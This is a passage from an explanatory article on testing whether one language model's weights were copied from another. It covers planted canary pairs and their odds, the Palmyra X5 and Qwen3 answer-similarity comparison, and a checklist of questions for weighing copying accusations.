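A developer can also plant invented pairs in the training data and later check whether another model completes them. One of Zhang's examples has a random value of six hexadecimal digits. A model not trained on the pair would have a 1 in 16⁶ chance of guessing this value, or about 1 in 17 million. The chance of guessing ten such values would be about 1 in 10⁷². The same calculation can't be made for real inscriptions, because another team might have trained on the same ones.

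Both kinds of pair can reveal a copy even if someone has rotated or shuffled its weights, but only someone who knows the private pairs can run the test. The test also can't fully distinguish copied weights from distillation, because a model trained on MiniCPM's answers could learn the inscriptions too if those answers included them. Someone would have had to ask MiniCPM about the inscriptions, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. Comparing the weights would show whether they were copied.

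### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3

In 2026, a question arose about the origin of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model without naming a base model. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares language models by their one-word answers. On 96 questions, the closest model to Palmyra X5 was Qwen3 235B Instruct, ahead of the next candidate by 2.3 nats (natural-logarithm units) per question, or a factor of about ten in probability. Palmyra X5 was also the closest model to Qwen3. An earlier analysis by Bruckner found that the two models were no further apart than two halves of one model's answers typically are.

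The method is fairly stable. When the researchers repeated it on fourteen models weeks to months later, the favourite answers matched on 89% of questions. But *Forty Questions* states that the similarity doesn't prove that one model derives from the other. Distillation could also produce similar answers. Writer bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so hidden instructions may affect the model's answers.

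Writer's report on the next version, Palmyra x6, names GLM-5.2 as its base. That doesn't reveal which model Palmyra X5 started from. An examiner with access to both sets of weights could test directly for shared ancestry.

### Questions to put to any accusation

- **What does the accuser say was copied?** Code, architecture, training data, outputs and weights each need their own evidence. Upstage's resemblance to GLM-4.5 in expert configuration, for example, concerns design choices that it openly acknowledges.

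- **What would two untrained models score?** A cosine similarity of 0.5 can be damning for weight matrices, while 0.97 can mean nothing for normalization scales.

- **How high do independent models score after training?** The accuser should report the highest scores among comparable control pairs, not just the average.

- **How much independent information does the statistic contain?** A few dozen layer averages that rise and fall together are far weaker evidence than the order of millions of neurons.

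- **Does the match survive once a shared mean or trend is gone?** The accuser should subtract the mean from normalization scales and a smooth curve from layer profiles, then compare what remains.

- **Could a copyist have changed the score without changing the output?** If so, a low score doesn't clear the accused.

- **Does the reply answer the accusation?** A statement about code licences doesn't explain similar weights, and a count of identical parameters doesn't rule out a rotated copy.

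- **Could both models descend from a third one?** A similarity score can't rule this out or show who copied whom, so the accuser also needs release dates and training records.

- **Can someone else repeat the comparison?** The accuser should publish the code, the exact model versions and the full table of scores, including the pairs that didn't fit.
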